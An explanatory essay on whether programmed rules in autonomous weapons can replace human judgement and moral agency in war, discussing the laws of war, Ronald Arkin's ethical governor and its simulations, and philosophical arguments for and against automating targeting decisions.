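# Whether encoded rules can replace human judgement and moral agency in war

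## What it would mean to replace judgement with rules

Armies have long given soldiers rules about whom they may kill and relied on the soldiers to judge how those rules apply in each situation. A weapon that selects and attacks its own targets changes this arrangement, because people must build in beforehand any restraint it will show. Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and governments disagree about whether anything morally necessary is lost when a program or fixed procedure replaces human judgement in the decision to kill.

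In a hypothetical case, a soldier is watching a road through a thermal camera at two in the morning. Enemy fighters have buried bombs along the road before. A man comes out of the dark with a shovel and starts digging beside it. He may be burying a bomb, or clearing a ditch so that water reaches his field before sunrise.

Suppose the soldier's army has issued a rule to fire on anyone who digs within five metres of a supply road between dusk and dawn. The soldier can apply it by estimating the distance and checking the time, without judging the man's intentions. But the rule gives the wrong answer whenever the digger is a farmer, and it doesn't help the soldier find out whether he is one. So the army tightens the rule to allow firing only if the person puts an object into the hole and covers it. Now the soldier has to decide whether the long shape in the man's hands is an artillery shell or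 a length of drainpipe. A further clause might deal with pipes, but then somebody would have to specify what a pipe looks like on a thermal camera at 400 metres. Each amendment makes part of the decision in advance and leaves the soldier with a smaller, or at least different, judgement to make. He still has to judge, for example, whether the army meant the rule to apply on a night when the river has flooded and half the village is out with shovels. Whether further drafting could eventually leave him nothing to judge is one of the main points in dispute, and this case does not settle it.

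Encoded rules are instructions that people fix in advance, in a program or a strict procedure, to determine when force is permissible. The order about diggers is one, even though a person carries it out. Human judgement is a person's assessment of what a particular situation requires, including whether a rule fits it. The soldier who remembers the flood and holds his fire is exercising judgement. He can also judge badly, and if he lost a friend on this road last week, he might use the same freedom to kill the farmer.

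Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for the act. It differs from judgement, though the two are easy to confuse. A very good bomb detector might match a wise sergeant's assessment of every man on every road, but nobody could put it on trial or expect it to feel shame. A soldier who shoots the farmer can face a court martial, explain what he saw and understand that he killed a man for clearing a ditch.

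### The law that any rule would have to fit

Any rules an army encodes must comply with the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which govern conduct in armed conflict. Much of the relevant text is in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty on international armed conflicts that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some states, including Turkey, have not joined it.

The basic rule is distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. Whether the man at the roadside may be attacked therefore depends almost entirely on who he is and what he is doing. An enemy soldier is ordinarily a lawful target whether or not he has a shovel. A civilian is protected "unless and for such time as" he takes a direct part in hostilities, which would include burying a bomb but not clearing a ditch. Under the treaty, a person who may or may not be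 a civilian is presumed to be one, and a similar presumption covers houses, schools and places of worship. A programmer could write either presumption in a single line of code, but the code would not work until someone decided how much doubt is enough to trigger it, and the treaty sets no threshold.

The proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Suppose the man really is burying a bomb, and a family is asleep in a house twenty metres away. He is a lawful target, but firing a missile large enough to kill the family too may still be unlawful. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the attack is judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand. The treaty contains no formula for weighing one against the other, and lawyers dispute what "excessive" means.

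Attackers must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians. For the soldier at the camera, that could mean watching for another ten minutes, sending a patrol to look, or waiting until the man has walked away from the house. Under the Protocol, enemy misconduct, such as hiding behind civilians, does not cancel this duty.

The treaty also bans attacks on people who are out of the fight, whom it calls *hors de combat*. These are people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The ban extends to anyone the attacker should, "in the circumstances", have recognised as out of the fight, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse. In an interview in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent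 Gisel, who heads the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said that a combatant may surrender or be wounded between the moment someone activates a weapon and the moment it fires. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, an Arabic-language report on the same diplomatic talks, adds that recognising a surrender may require understanding a gesture in its context.

Some of the law is more precise. Nobody may attack a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress during the descent. This is close to a rule a machine could follow, but the same article does not protect airborne troops, so someone or something still has to distinguish a paratrooper from a pilot who has bailed out.

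Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when and how its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. Once the soldier is sure about the bomb, the law might permit him to fire while his rules of engagement still required him to call headquarters first. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* summarises the US policy, which requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to comply with both the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Rules of engagement are probably the closest thing armies already have to encoded rules, but armies ordinarily issue them to people, who can ask what an order was for.

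### Autonomous weapons and the people around them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It has never been universally accepted. In July 2026, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what the term meant. Two months later, 128 countries accepted a common text at the United Nations in Geneva, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

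The chair of those talks explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon still falls within it if people choose a category of target in advance, such as armoured vehicles, and the system itself determines which ones to attack. The case is different if the attackers have themselves identified a particular formation to strike. A weapon can therefore follow human instructions exactly and still be fully autonomous in this sense. The person who launched it may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews puts it in its account of the talks.

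Gisel counts anti-personnel mines and warship missile defences among autonomous weapons that have existed for decades. A simple pressure mine has an encoded rule with one condition, that enough weight presses on it.

People can stand in three relations to a weapon's decisions:

- A human decides each attack. An armed drone may fly itself to the area, but an operator watches the camera, picks the target and orders the shot.
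- A human supervises. The system starts attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- No human intervenes. After activation the system finds and attacks targets alone.

Engineers speak of a human in, on or out of the loop, but the border between supervision and its absence is hard to draw. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, treats it as a matter of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that a commander can switch on to engage anything moving in an area, and can switch off again. The entry nevertheless places the gun among weapons with no human in the loop, together with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, because a person monitors and reacts so much less ably than the machine. Gisel describes warship defences as systems that soldiers oversee without approving each strike. Both descriptions can be true of the same gun. How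 much a supervisor can contribute depends largely on how many seconds he has and whether he can understand in that time what the machine is about to do. The US definition avoids the difficulty by counting operator-supervised weapons as autonomous.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve, so on paper a human decides each attack. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian report, cites the Guardian for one example, the Israeli army's use of AI to compile target lists in Gaza. It also mentions semi-autonomous drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which AI controls during the final approach. If the operator has already chosen the target, the AI is only steering the drone, and a person still decides whom to attack.

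How a machine reaches its output is separate from how closely anyone watches it. Some weapons follow written rules. According to the encyclopedia entry, Iron Dome's radar first detects an object, and the system then uses properties such as direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target. Engineers can write such tests down, and an officer can read them. A trained model is an AI system that learns its behaviour from data, so nobody writes the rules. To build one for the roadside, engineers might collect thousands of recordings of people digging, label those who were laying bombs, and train the model until it returned a score for each new digger, say 0.87. The program would contain no written rule about drainpipes. Not every autonomous weapon uses AI, as Anews points out, and the behaviour of those that do may be harder to predict or explain.

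One weapon can combine written rules with a trained model. If the model produces a score of 0.87 and a written rule forbids firing below 0.95, people have set the threshold, but the model produces the score it is applied to. An objection to written rules therefore does not automatically apply to trained models, and the defence that an officer can read written rules does not carry over to them either.

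### Three questions and five positions

The debate often treats three separate questions as one. Could rules produce the right outcomes, above all fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers cause? Would right outcomes be enough if nobody capable of responding to moral reasons had made the decision? How would relying on rules affect the practice of war over time?

*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots published by Human Rights Watch, lists unlawful killings and algorithmic bias alongside the erosion of accountability, and warns that wide deployment could weaken long-standing legal restraints. A more accurate machine would partly address the concern about unlawful killings but not the one about accountability. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, quoted in the *Warfare*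 entry, argued in 2005 that robots feel no hunger or fear, do not forget their orders, and would do a better job than humans, but his argument concerns only outcomes. Gisel's objection that weapons aimed at people reduce human beings to data would stand even if the machine never hit the wrong person.

The roadside case shows that these questions are separate. Suppose a machine fires on the digger, and he was burying a bomb. The outcome is right. But if the program matched only digging and darkness, it would also have killed the farmer, and one may think that either man was owed more thought than that. Suppose the machine then improves until the army trusts it enough to put sensors on every road in the province. To use invented numbers, soldiers who fired 100 times and killed five farmers might be replaced by machines that fire 1,000 times and kill ten. The error rate would fall from 5 per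 cent to 1 per cent, but twice as many farmers would die. Tests of the machine's accuracy could establish the error rate, but not how often an army would use the machine or whether a correct result was all that the man at the roadside was owed.

Two of the main positions favour encoded rules and three oppose them. The most optimistic is that a robot could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do if it had something like the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that checks a proposed lethal action against encoded rules and blocks it if it fails. The other position in favour is that encoded rules replace nobody's judgement, because the people who write the rules and deploy the weapon have already made the decision. Some opponents deny that moral judgement has codifiability, meaning that it can be reduced to a finite set of rules that one can apply without further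 judgement. Others hold that only a moral agent may decide to kill a person. In their view, handing the decision to a machine wrongs the victim and may open a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm. A third group argues that nobody can perfect violence, and that trying to do so by rule encourages systematic killing, which is organised through classification, calculation and routine.

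## The case that programmed rules could outperform soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin wrote that he was convinced unmanned systems could behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers can, though he did not expect them to be perfectly ethical. Because he compares robots with the soldiers who would otherwise do the fighting, a critic would have to show that soldiers in the same place would have killed fewer civilians. An example of a robot killing a farmer by mistake would not be enough to refute him.

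Arkin (2015) thinks soldiers' conduct sets a low standard for programmed rules to beat. He says he respects soldiers, but that war puts them in situations no human was designed for, and he is pessimistic about reforming how people behave there. Part of his evidence is a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

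A comparison between robots and soldiers must also consider military effectiveness, because a robot that never fired would kill no civilians but would be useless to an army. In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin asks for better compliance with the laws of war without any loss of mission performance. He argues that there might be a moral imperative to use a robot that achieved both. He points out that Human Rights Watch has made a similar argument for using precision-guided munitions in cities, and he finds it contradictory that it wants to ban autonomous weapons before research has established whether they would protect civilians better.

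### Why a robot might do better

Arkin gives six reasons, most of which he repeated almost unchanged from 2010 to 2020. His first is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A frightened soldier may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A commander could send a machine to within a few metres of the man with the shovel, and if the man was burying a bomb and set it off, the army would lose a machine rather than a soldier. The robot can therefore hold its fire when it is unsure, and take risks for a civilian that few people would take.

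Designers can also build robots without anger, fear or frustration, so a robot would not take revenge for a friend's death. And a robot need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The remaining three arguments concern information. Robots could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that works through walls. Before firing, they could combine reports from many sources faster than any person could. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report abuses by anyone in the team, and its presence alone might deter some.

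An army could have several of these advantages without letting a machine make the decision. A remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger and carries good sensors. Arkin replies that abuses happen with these drones too, and that distance can make killing easier because the operator does not have to face the result. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, a philosopher's essay that supports much of his case, disputes the last point. Drone operators may watch a man for hours and see his wife and children, which an artillery officer never does. If distance does not make killing easier for drone operators, the case for removing them must rest mainly on speed and on the mistakes people make under stress.

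Arkin limits the claim to what he calls bounded morality, which means that a robot has to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers built it for. His examples include clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He would use such robots alongside soldiers in high-intensity wars between states, but not in counterinsurgencies, where they would be more likely to meet civilians. Arkin would therefore probably not use his machines in the case of the man digging at the roadside.

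This limit makes the claim easier to believe but weakens its link to his evidence. Much of his evidence of soldiers' misconduct comes from Vietnam and Iraq, where American troops were often fighting insurgents. The 2013 essay recommends robots especially for combat in which soldiers have a greater tendency or opportunity to break the law, but he rules out some of the worst of that combat.

### How the ethical governor decides

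By 2009, Arkin and two of his students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, had built the ethical governor, which applies encoded rules to a robot's use of lethal force. They named it after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. It sits between the robot's weapons and its ordinary control software, which proposes the actions. If a lethal action violates one of these constraints, the governor replaces it with a null response and reports which constraint it failed, so that the operator or the robot's planning software can look for another way to carry out the mission.

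The robot's perceptual system must first assign each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a number, λ, for how certain it is of that class. People set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission. Suppose τ for combatants is 0.95 and the system classes the roadside digger as a combatant with λ = 0.80. The robot may not attack him, although it could move to get a better view. If the better view raised λ to 0.96, which is above the threshold, the robot would run the legal checks that follow on the assumption that he is a combatant.

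The program then turns the sensor data, maps and mission orders into logical assertions. One might be that the target is inside an area where the robot is allowed to attack, and another that the target is close to a medical facility. The program recomputes these assertions each time the control software proposes an action.

It compares the assertions with a list of constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and its entry records whether it comes from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, whether it is active for this mission, and what it means in ordinary English. It also has a logical form that the program can evaluate. For the prohibition on attacking cultural property, this is:

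*TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*

The prohibition applies when the robot has identified its target with enough certainty and the target is near a cultural landmark. Rules of engagement can change from mission to mission, but the design requires a special two-key permission for any change to the constraints that encode the laws of war.

The program checks prohibitions first. If any applies, the robot does not fire. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the program also changes his status to noncombatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner.

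Passing every prohibition is still not enough. At least one active obligation must also apply, for example an order that the robot must attack enemy convoys. If F₁ to Fₘ are the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the active obligations, the program goes on only when this is true:

(not F₁ and … and not Fₘ) and (O₁ or … or Oₙ)

A single prohibition overrides any number of obligations, and the robot never fires without an obligation to do so. Requiring a duty to kill restricts the robot, strange as that may seem, because the robot then leaves alone any lawful target that its orders do not require it to attack.

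The last step determines how to attack. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks each position from which the robot could release it. It rejects any position that would violate a prohibition, for instance because the blast would damage a hospital. For each remaining position, it estimates what the designers call carnage, which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. It selects the position with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is too high given the target's importance, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

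A small table determines what is too high. It sets five levels of military necessity, meaning how important it is to destroy the target, against four levels of collateral damage:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
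| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The designers describe these values as purely hypothetical, so the table doesn't show how many civilian deaths they think a tank is worth. Levels 3 and 4 are identical. At level 5 the table forbids nothing, but the separate prohibitions, such as the one protecting hospitals, would still apply.

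The table stands in for the legal test of proportionality, but people must do a good deal of weighing before the program can use it. In an interview with Weng, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin said that a human assigns the military necessity of the target. Someone must also decide where low collateral damage ends and medium begins. The program then only has to find the right cell.

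### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin and his students tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for simulating robot missions. The simulated drone flew a fixed route to find and attack enemy forces. It could attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. For the demonstration, they had the control software propose an attack on every enemy the drone identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. They set military necessity at 2 because they assumed there were no high-priority targets in the area.

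In one scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the first kill zone. The control software proposes an attack. The program generates assertions that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers, is in the kill zone and is near a cultural landmark. The designers count a cemetery as a landmark, so the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies, and the governor blocks the attack before the program chooses a weapon.

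In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy in the second kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi standing to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and an active obligation requires attacking enemy convoys. The program therefore begins its search with a GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb. It rejects a release position from which the bomb would damage the hospital. It must also avoid damaging the apartment building, because the target is not important enough to justify that damage. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack, although people in the taxi may die. No available position would have completely removed the danger to civilians, and the table permits low collateral damage at level 2, a category that included the possible deaths in the taxi.

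The drone was also carrying four Hellfire missiles. In the simulation's invented weapon statistics, a Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, but it has only a 20 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 90 per cent for the bomb. If each missile had an independent chance, firing all four would succeed about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander might still prefer the bomb, but the algorithm as written does not compare the two options. It tries the most effective weapon first and stops at the first one with an acceptable release position. Whoever chose that order partly decided how much risk the people in the taxi should bear, and an officer who read only the list of prohibitions would not see that decision.

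Suppose the same soldiers are mourning at a grave in an unmarked field instead of a cemetery, still inside the kill zone. Because the drone's map shows no cultural landmark there, the prohibition that saved them in the cemetery no longer applies. If the orders include an obligation to attack groups of enemy soldiers, like the one for convoys, the program goes on to choose a weapon. There are no buildings nearby, so if the perceptual system has classed everyone at the graveside as a combatant, the expected collateral damage is zero. The table permits that even at the lowest level of necessity, and the drone attacks.

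The attack might be lawful, since enemy soldiers are ordinarily legitimate targets at a funeral, as elsewhere. But the comparison shows that the program spared the mourners in the cemetery because a constraint protected the site where they were standing. None of the assertions listed for the scenario records that people were burying someone. A person watching the same images might take the burial as a reason to wait, or to wonder whether the dead man's parents were in the crowd. Programmers could add a prohibition on attacking funerals, but they would then need software that recognises a funeral in a field. The question of codifiability is whether such additions could ever be complete.

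The governor does better where the law protects a place that people can mark in advance. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* compares the cemetery scenario with the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. It argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital by itself, because its no-fire areas would include hospitals. This seems right, provided that someone had entered the correct coordinates and the drone had correctly identified its target.

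### What the simulation took for granted

Both scenarios begin after the drone has found the enemy and correctly identified him, which is the hardest part. Arkin and his students call it a major assumption of their research that machines will be able to tell targets apart accurately, and measure their own uncertainty, despite the confusion of battle. They built software for acting on that information once a robot has it. In 2010, Arkin's list of "daunting problems remaining" included developing perceptual algorithms good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants and translating the law into a form that machines can use.

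*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that someone or something must classify the situation before any coded rule can apply, and that even people find this extremely hard when fighters wear no uniforms. It does not rule out that robots might one day be statistically better soldiers, but it asks whether it would be better to use AI to abolish war.

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* gives two replies to doubts about what machines can distinguish. The first is that only further research can settle the question. The second is that the difficulty depends on the task. A red cross painted on a roof is easy to detect, and Britain's Brimstone missile, in its autonomous mode, only has to tell one category of vehicle from another, such as tanks from passenger cars. The second reply is convincing for Brimstone, but room clearing, one of the missions Arkin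 recommends, is different. A robot entering a house may meet a man with his hands half raised, and the prohibition on shooting someone who has surrendered will not help him if the robot's perceptual system does not register his surrender. Arkin's 2013 essay includes recognizing people who are out of the fight among the profound technical challenges still to be solved.

The simulation also did not test soldiers on the same funeral and convoy scenarios, so it could not test the claim that programmed rules would outperform people. It does show that a program can apply a prohibition whenever its conditions are true and identify the constraint that stopped an attack. Both are real advantages over a tired lieutenant. Arkin values being able to identify the constraint so much that he prefers explicit logic to neural networks, which he says may produce good results without being able to explain them.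 He also told Weng that his team had largely kept machine learning out of the military design for fear that a robot would start to generalise about targets in the field.

The team did, however, allow for one kind of adjustment in a separate component. If an attack causes more damage than the robot forecast, simulated guilt makes the robot less likely to use that weapon in similar circumstances, and after enough bad results it stops attacking altogether. The governor can only check a forecast, while this mechanism responds after the forecast has proved wrong, when the people it missed may already be dead.

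Paul Hyman reported in Communications of the ACM that a human operator can override the governor, either by stopping the robot from shooting or by insisting that it shoot after the governor has blocked an attack. The second kind of override requires two people to sign off, and the system sends a message to military lawyers for later review. An angry operator could therefore still force an attack, but would need a second person to agree and would leave a record.

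Many people might not accept a comparison with soldiers as the right test, even if it favoured robots. In his final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) reports an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the general public. Sixty-six per cent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 69 per cent thought that robots would make wars easier to start. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the sample doesn't represent the public as a whole, though one might have expected such a group to be lenient towards robots.

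### What became of the design

The Army Research Office funded the project with a three-year grant of $300,000, which was smaller than any of Arkin's earlier Defense Department grants. He suggested to Hyman that the sum might reflect how enthusiastic the department was about the subject. He said he got little or no feedback after he handed in the work. The project ended around 2010. Arkin told Weng that he had never intended the prototype for use in the field, though he hoped that others might take up its core ideas. The 2013 essay describes the research as "baby-steps".

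The governor's main later use was in healthcare. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face so that a carer can no longer see what the patient feels, which can harm their relationship. Arkin's group adapted the governor for a robot that steps in when, for example, the two start shouting at each other. Its rules came from occupational therapy guidelines instead of the laws of war. At the time of the 2017 interview, the group was testing it with people aged 50 or older, but not yet with Parkinson's patients.

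DARPA (2024), the US military's research agency, has since announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Testing Arkin's claim would require measurements like these, along with results for soldiers on the same tasks.

Arkin has continued to make this argument while opposing early deployment. In 2013 and 2015 he supported a moratorium rather than a ban because research might yet show that the weapons save lives. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) repeated that the weapons should outperform soldiers in avoiding civilian casualties before anyone accepts them, and added that governments should ban them if they cannot reduce collateral damage. His IEEE Computer Society speaker profile, *Ronald Arkin*, lists a talk for 2023 to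 2025 in which he still makes the humanitarian case and warns that hasty deployment could lead to "dystopian futures".

Armies may already have used autonomous weapons without waiting for such a test. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist about a trial two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar and says the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight, but treats the report as unconfirmed. If the description is accurate, these drones applied the equivalent of one condition from Arkin's program, that the target is inside the kill zone.

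## The case that encoded rules are human decisions made in advance

If the report of the Ukrainian drone trial is accurate, some writers would say that the people who launched the drones decided to kill and that the drones only carried out the decision. These writers deny that a machine decides anything, so they see encoded rules as human judgement exercised earlier.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that many critics talk about autonomous weapons as if they were people. One of them is Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations and held that a human being should decide afresh each time whether to use lethal force. Heller replies that a weapon only executes targeting rules that people gave it before they activated it. In an example he borrows, the weapon aims and fires if the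 camera image matches one in the database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching. In Heller's view, the human who decided to kill is whoever determined which kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack.

Suppose a colonel sets up an automatic gun beside the road and programs it to fire on anyone who digs within five metres after dark. At two in the morning it kills the farmer. On Heller's account, the colonel decided on that killing, much as if he had given a sentry the same order. He therefore can't excuse himself by saying that the machine chose the farmer.

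The ethicist Deane-Peter Baker takes a similar view in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), which Heller quotes. Baker argues that if the weapon has made no decision, it makes no sense to say that a human has ceded or delegated one to it. In everyday language, he says, a person controls a thing if they intend it to behave in a certain way and can make it do so. The person need not know in advance exactly what it will hit.

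Whether the colonel passes this test depends on how one describes his intention. The gun did what he intended if he meant it to fire on anyone who dug there. But if he meant it to fire on people burying bombs, he did not intend it to kill the farmer, and he had less control than he thought.

### Torpedoes, mines and unaimed fire

The ICRC objects that, even if the machine decides nothing, the person who activates the weapon is arguably not applying their intention to each attack, because they do not know its exact targets. Heller answers that the same is true of weapons and tactics that armed forces have used for decades without ethical objection.

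Heller takes one example from Baker, the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew fires it after a sonar contact, and it seeks any submarine within range. Another example is CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine that could distinguish friendly from enemy submarines by their sound and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came near. Heller also cites reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at a place where they suspect the enemy is hiding to make him reveal himself by moving or shooting back.

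In a 2021 report for CNAS, an American think tank, former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work describes a radar-guided glide bomb that the US Navy used against ships in 1945. He also describes munitions that release several smaller ones over a group of targets, where each smaller one selects its own target.

Baker concludes that if some generality is acceptable in artillery and homing torpedoes, generality cannot be what is wrong with autonomous weapons. He adds that an autonomous weapon could make an attack more specific, because a commander who would otherwise have to saturate a field with explosives might send a weapon that attacks only the armoured vehicles in it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related legal argument that critics hold these weapons to a standard that is not part of the principle of distinction.

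These precedents show that a person can decide to attack a class of targets without knowing which members he will hit. But most of them involve only a short delay. The helicopter crew has just detected a submarine. Soldiers who fire on a suspected position can usually see it and can stop if a child runs out. An operator using the munitions in Work's report has already picked out the group.

CAPTOR is the closest precedent because it could remain armed after the crew that laid it had left. But its targets were enemy submarines, which have no civilian passengers and which it could identify by their sound. Even so, if the two sides had agreed a ceasefire while the mine was on the seabed, somebody would have had to disable it, because a Soviet submarine would have sounded the same as before.

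Anti-personnel mines count against Heller's argument. The person who lays a mine chooses the place, and the mine's one-condition rule is perfectly predictable. Most states have nevertheless banned these mines by treaty, largely because they go on killing civilians for years after the soldiers have gone. That objection does not depend on believing that mines make decisions.

*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, also distinguishes older automatic defences from some newer weapons by how predictable they are to their users. The older defences have fixed and fairly simple target profiles, such as a projectile in the sky, so their operators are more likely to understand what might trigger them. Some newer weapons move, recognise more complex targets or cooperate in swarms, so their users may be less able to foresee an attack.

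### Choosing a setting where the weapon needs no moral judgement

The philosopher Susanne Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, rejects four arguments that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon made it. She is willing to say that the weapon makes decisions, so her argument does not depend on Heller being right about the word "decision". Her claim is also narrower than his. She argues that a weapon need not be able to deliberate morally if people confine it to settings where almost any attack it makes would be permissible, because people exercise the moral judgement when they choose the setting.

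*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, an article that opposes a universal ban, describes a setting of this kind. An air force closes a zone to civilian traffic, so that everyone in it is a combatant, and sends in unmanned fighters to attack enemy aircraft. The crew of a modern warplane can surrender only by bailing out, so the fighters do not have to recognise a surrender by a crew still in the aircraft.

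Suppose a commander closes such a zone from four until six in the morning and programs the fighters to attack any aircraft that does not transmit a friendly code. The program contains nothing about civilians or mercy. If 1,000 aircraft without the code entered zones like this during a war, and one was a lost airliner, a weapon that attacked them all would make one wrongful attack.

A weapon that followed an equally simple rule at the roadside would do far worse. Suppose 1,000 people dig there after dark, of whom 50 are burying bombs and the rest are farmers. A gun that fired on every digger would be wrong 950 times. If engineers added a detector that caught 45 of the 50 bombers, it could mistake only about one farmer in 21,000 for a bomber if no more than one attack in 1,000 were to be wrongful. These figures are invented, and counting attacks ignores the fact that an airliner may carry 300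 people. But they show how much the setting can affect the ability to tell people apart that a rule requires, since the fighters need hardly any and the gun needs an extraordinary amount.

A setting can also stop being safe while the weapon works as its designers intended. Suppose the army moves the villagers away, fences off the road and sets the gun to fire on anyone who digs inside the fence. On the first night, almost everyone it could hit is an enemy fighter. Ten days later the river floods, and families come back through a gap in the fence to save their fields. The gun is still set to fire on anyone who digs, which now includes these farmers.

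*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* accepts that using the fighters outside their zone would probably be wrong, whether through a commander's decision or a malfunction, but points out that this is true of any weapon used inappropriately. That is a fair reply if a commander sends the fighters over a civilian airport. It works less well for the flooded village, because nobody used the gun inappropriately on the night the commander switched it on. His judgement about the road was correct when he made it but later went out of date.

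Burri's argument therefore supports using an autonomous weapon only while the conditions that made its setting safe still hold. It gives little support for using one that has to tell fighters from residents in a city.

### Why an earlier decision might be a better one

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh makes the stronger claim that the values behind the rule of law require people to automate it as far as possible, including the laws of war. The rule of law is supposed to make people live by principles impartially, but the humans who administer it are biased, weak-willed and easily exhausted. Programmers can take their time writing a rule, with colleagues checking their work and people with other interests commenting on it. The machine can then apply the rule under pressure without the failings a person would show.

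MacIntosh gives the example of a government that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons to avenge old religious conflicts. He suggests that the government might do better to send autonomous weapons it has programmed itself, which would interrupt the cycle of revenge.

He recognises that his argument may depend on what law is. He distinguishes a rote conception, in which officials apply unambiguous rules literally and without exception, from a deliberation conception, in which people argue about what ambiguous rules mean and whether they fit the case. If the deliberation conception is right, he thinks machines could take over only the parts of law that come close to clear rules, such as parking enforcement and much of income tax collection. Even if the rote conception is right, a machine might have to be able to decide whether to comply, because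 knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it.

The roadside rule is harder to apply than a parking regulation because someone must first find out whether the man is burying a bomb. MacIntosh says that perception is harder to automate than the "higher" functions of law and morality. His argument is therefore most persuasive after something has already classified the man correctly, which is the stage where Arkin's ethical governor begins. The parking analogy also overlooks that a driver can appeal a mistaken ticket, while a farmer killed by mistake has no remedy.

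In *Fire and Forget* (2021), MacIntosh argues that reconsidering an attack after activating a weapon can make things worse. This responds to the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, who had argued that a human should decide in the moment before a weapon takes effect, because that is the last chance to reconsider. MacIntosh points out that a commander may think most clearly before the battle and expect confusion or temptation later. A radio link for recalling the weapon may also give the enemy a way to hack it. And if killing were permissible only with a chance to reconsider at the last moment, nobody could permissibly use a gun, because a bullet can't be stopped just before it hits.

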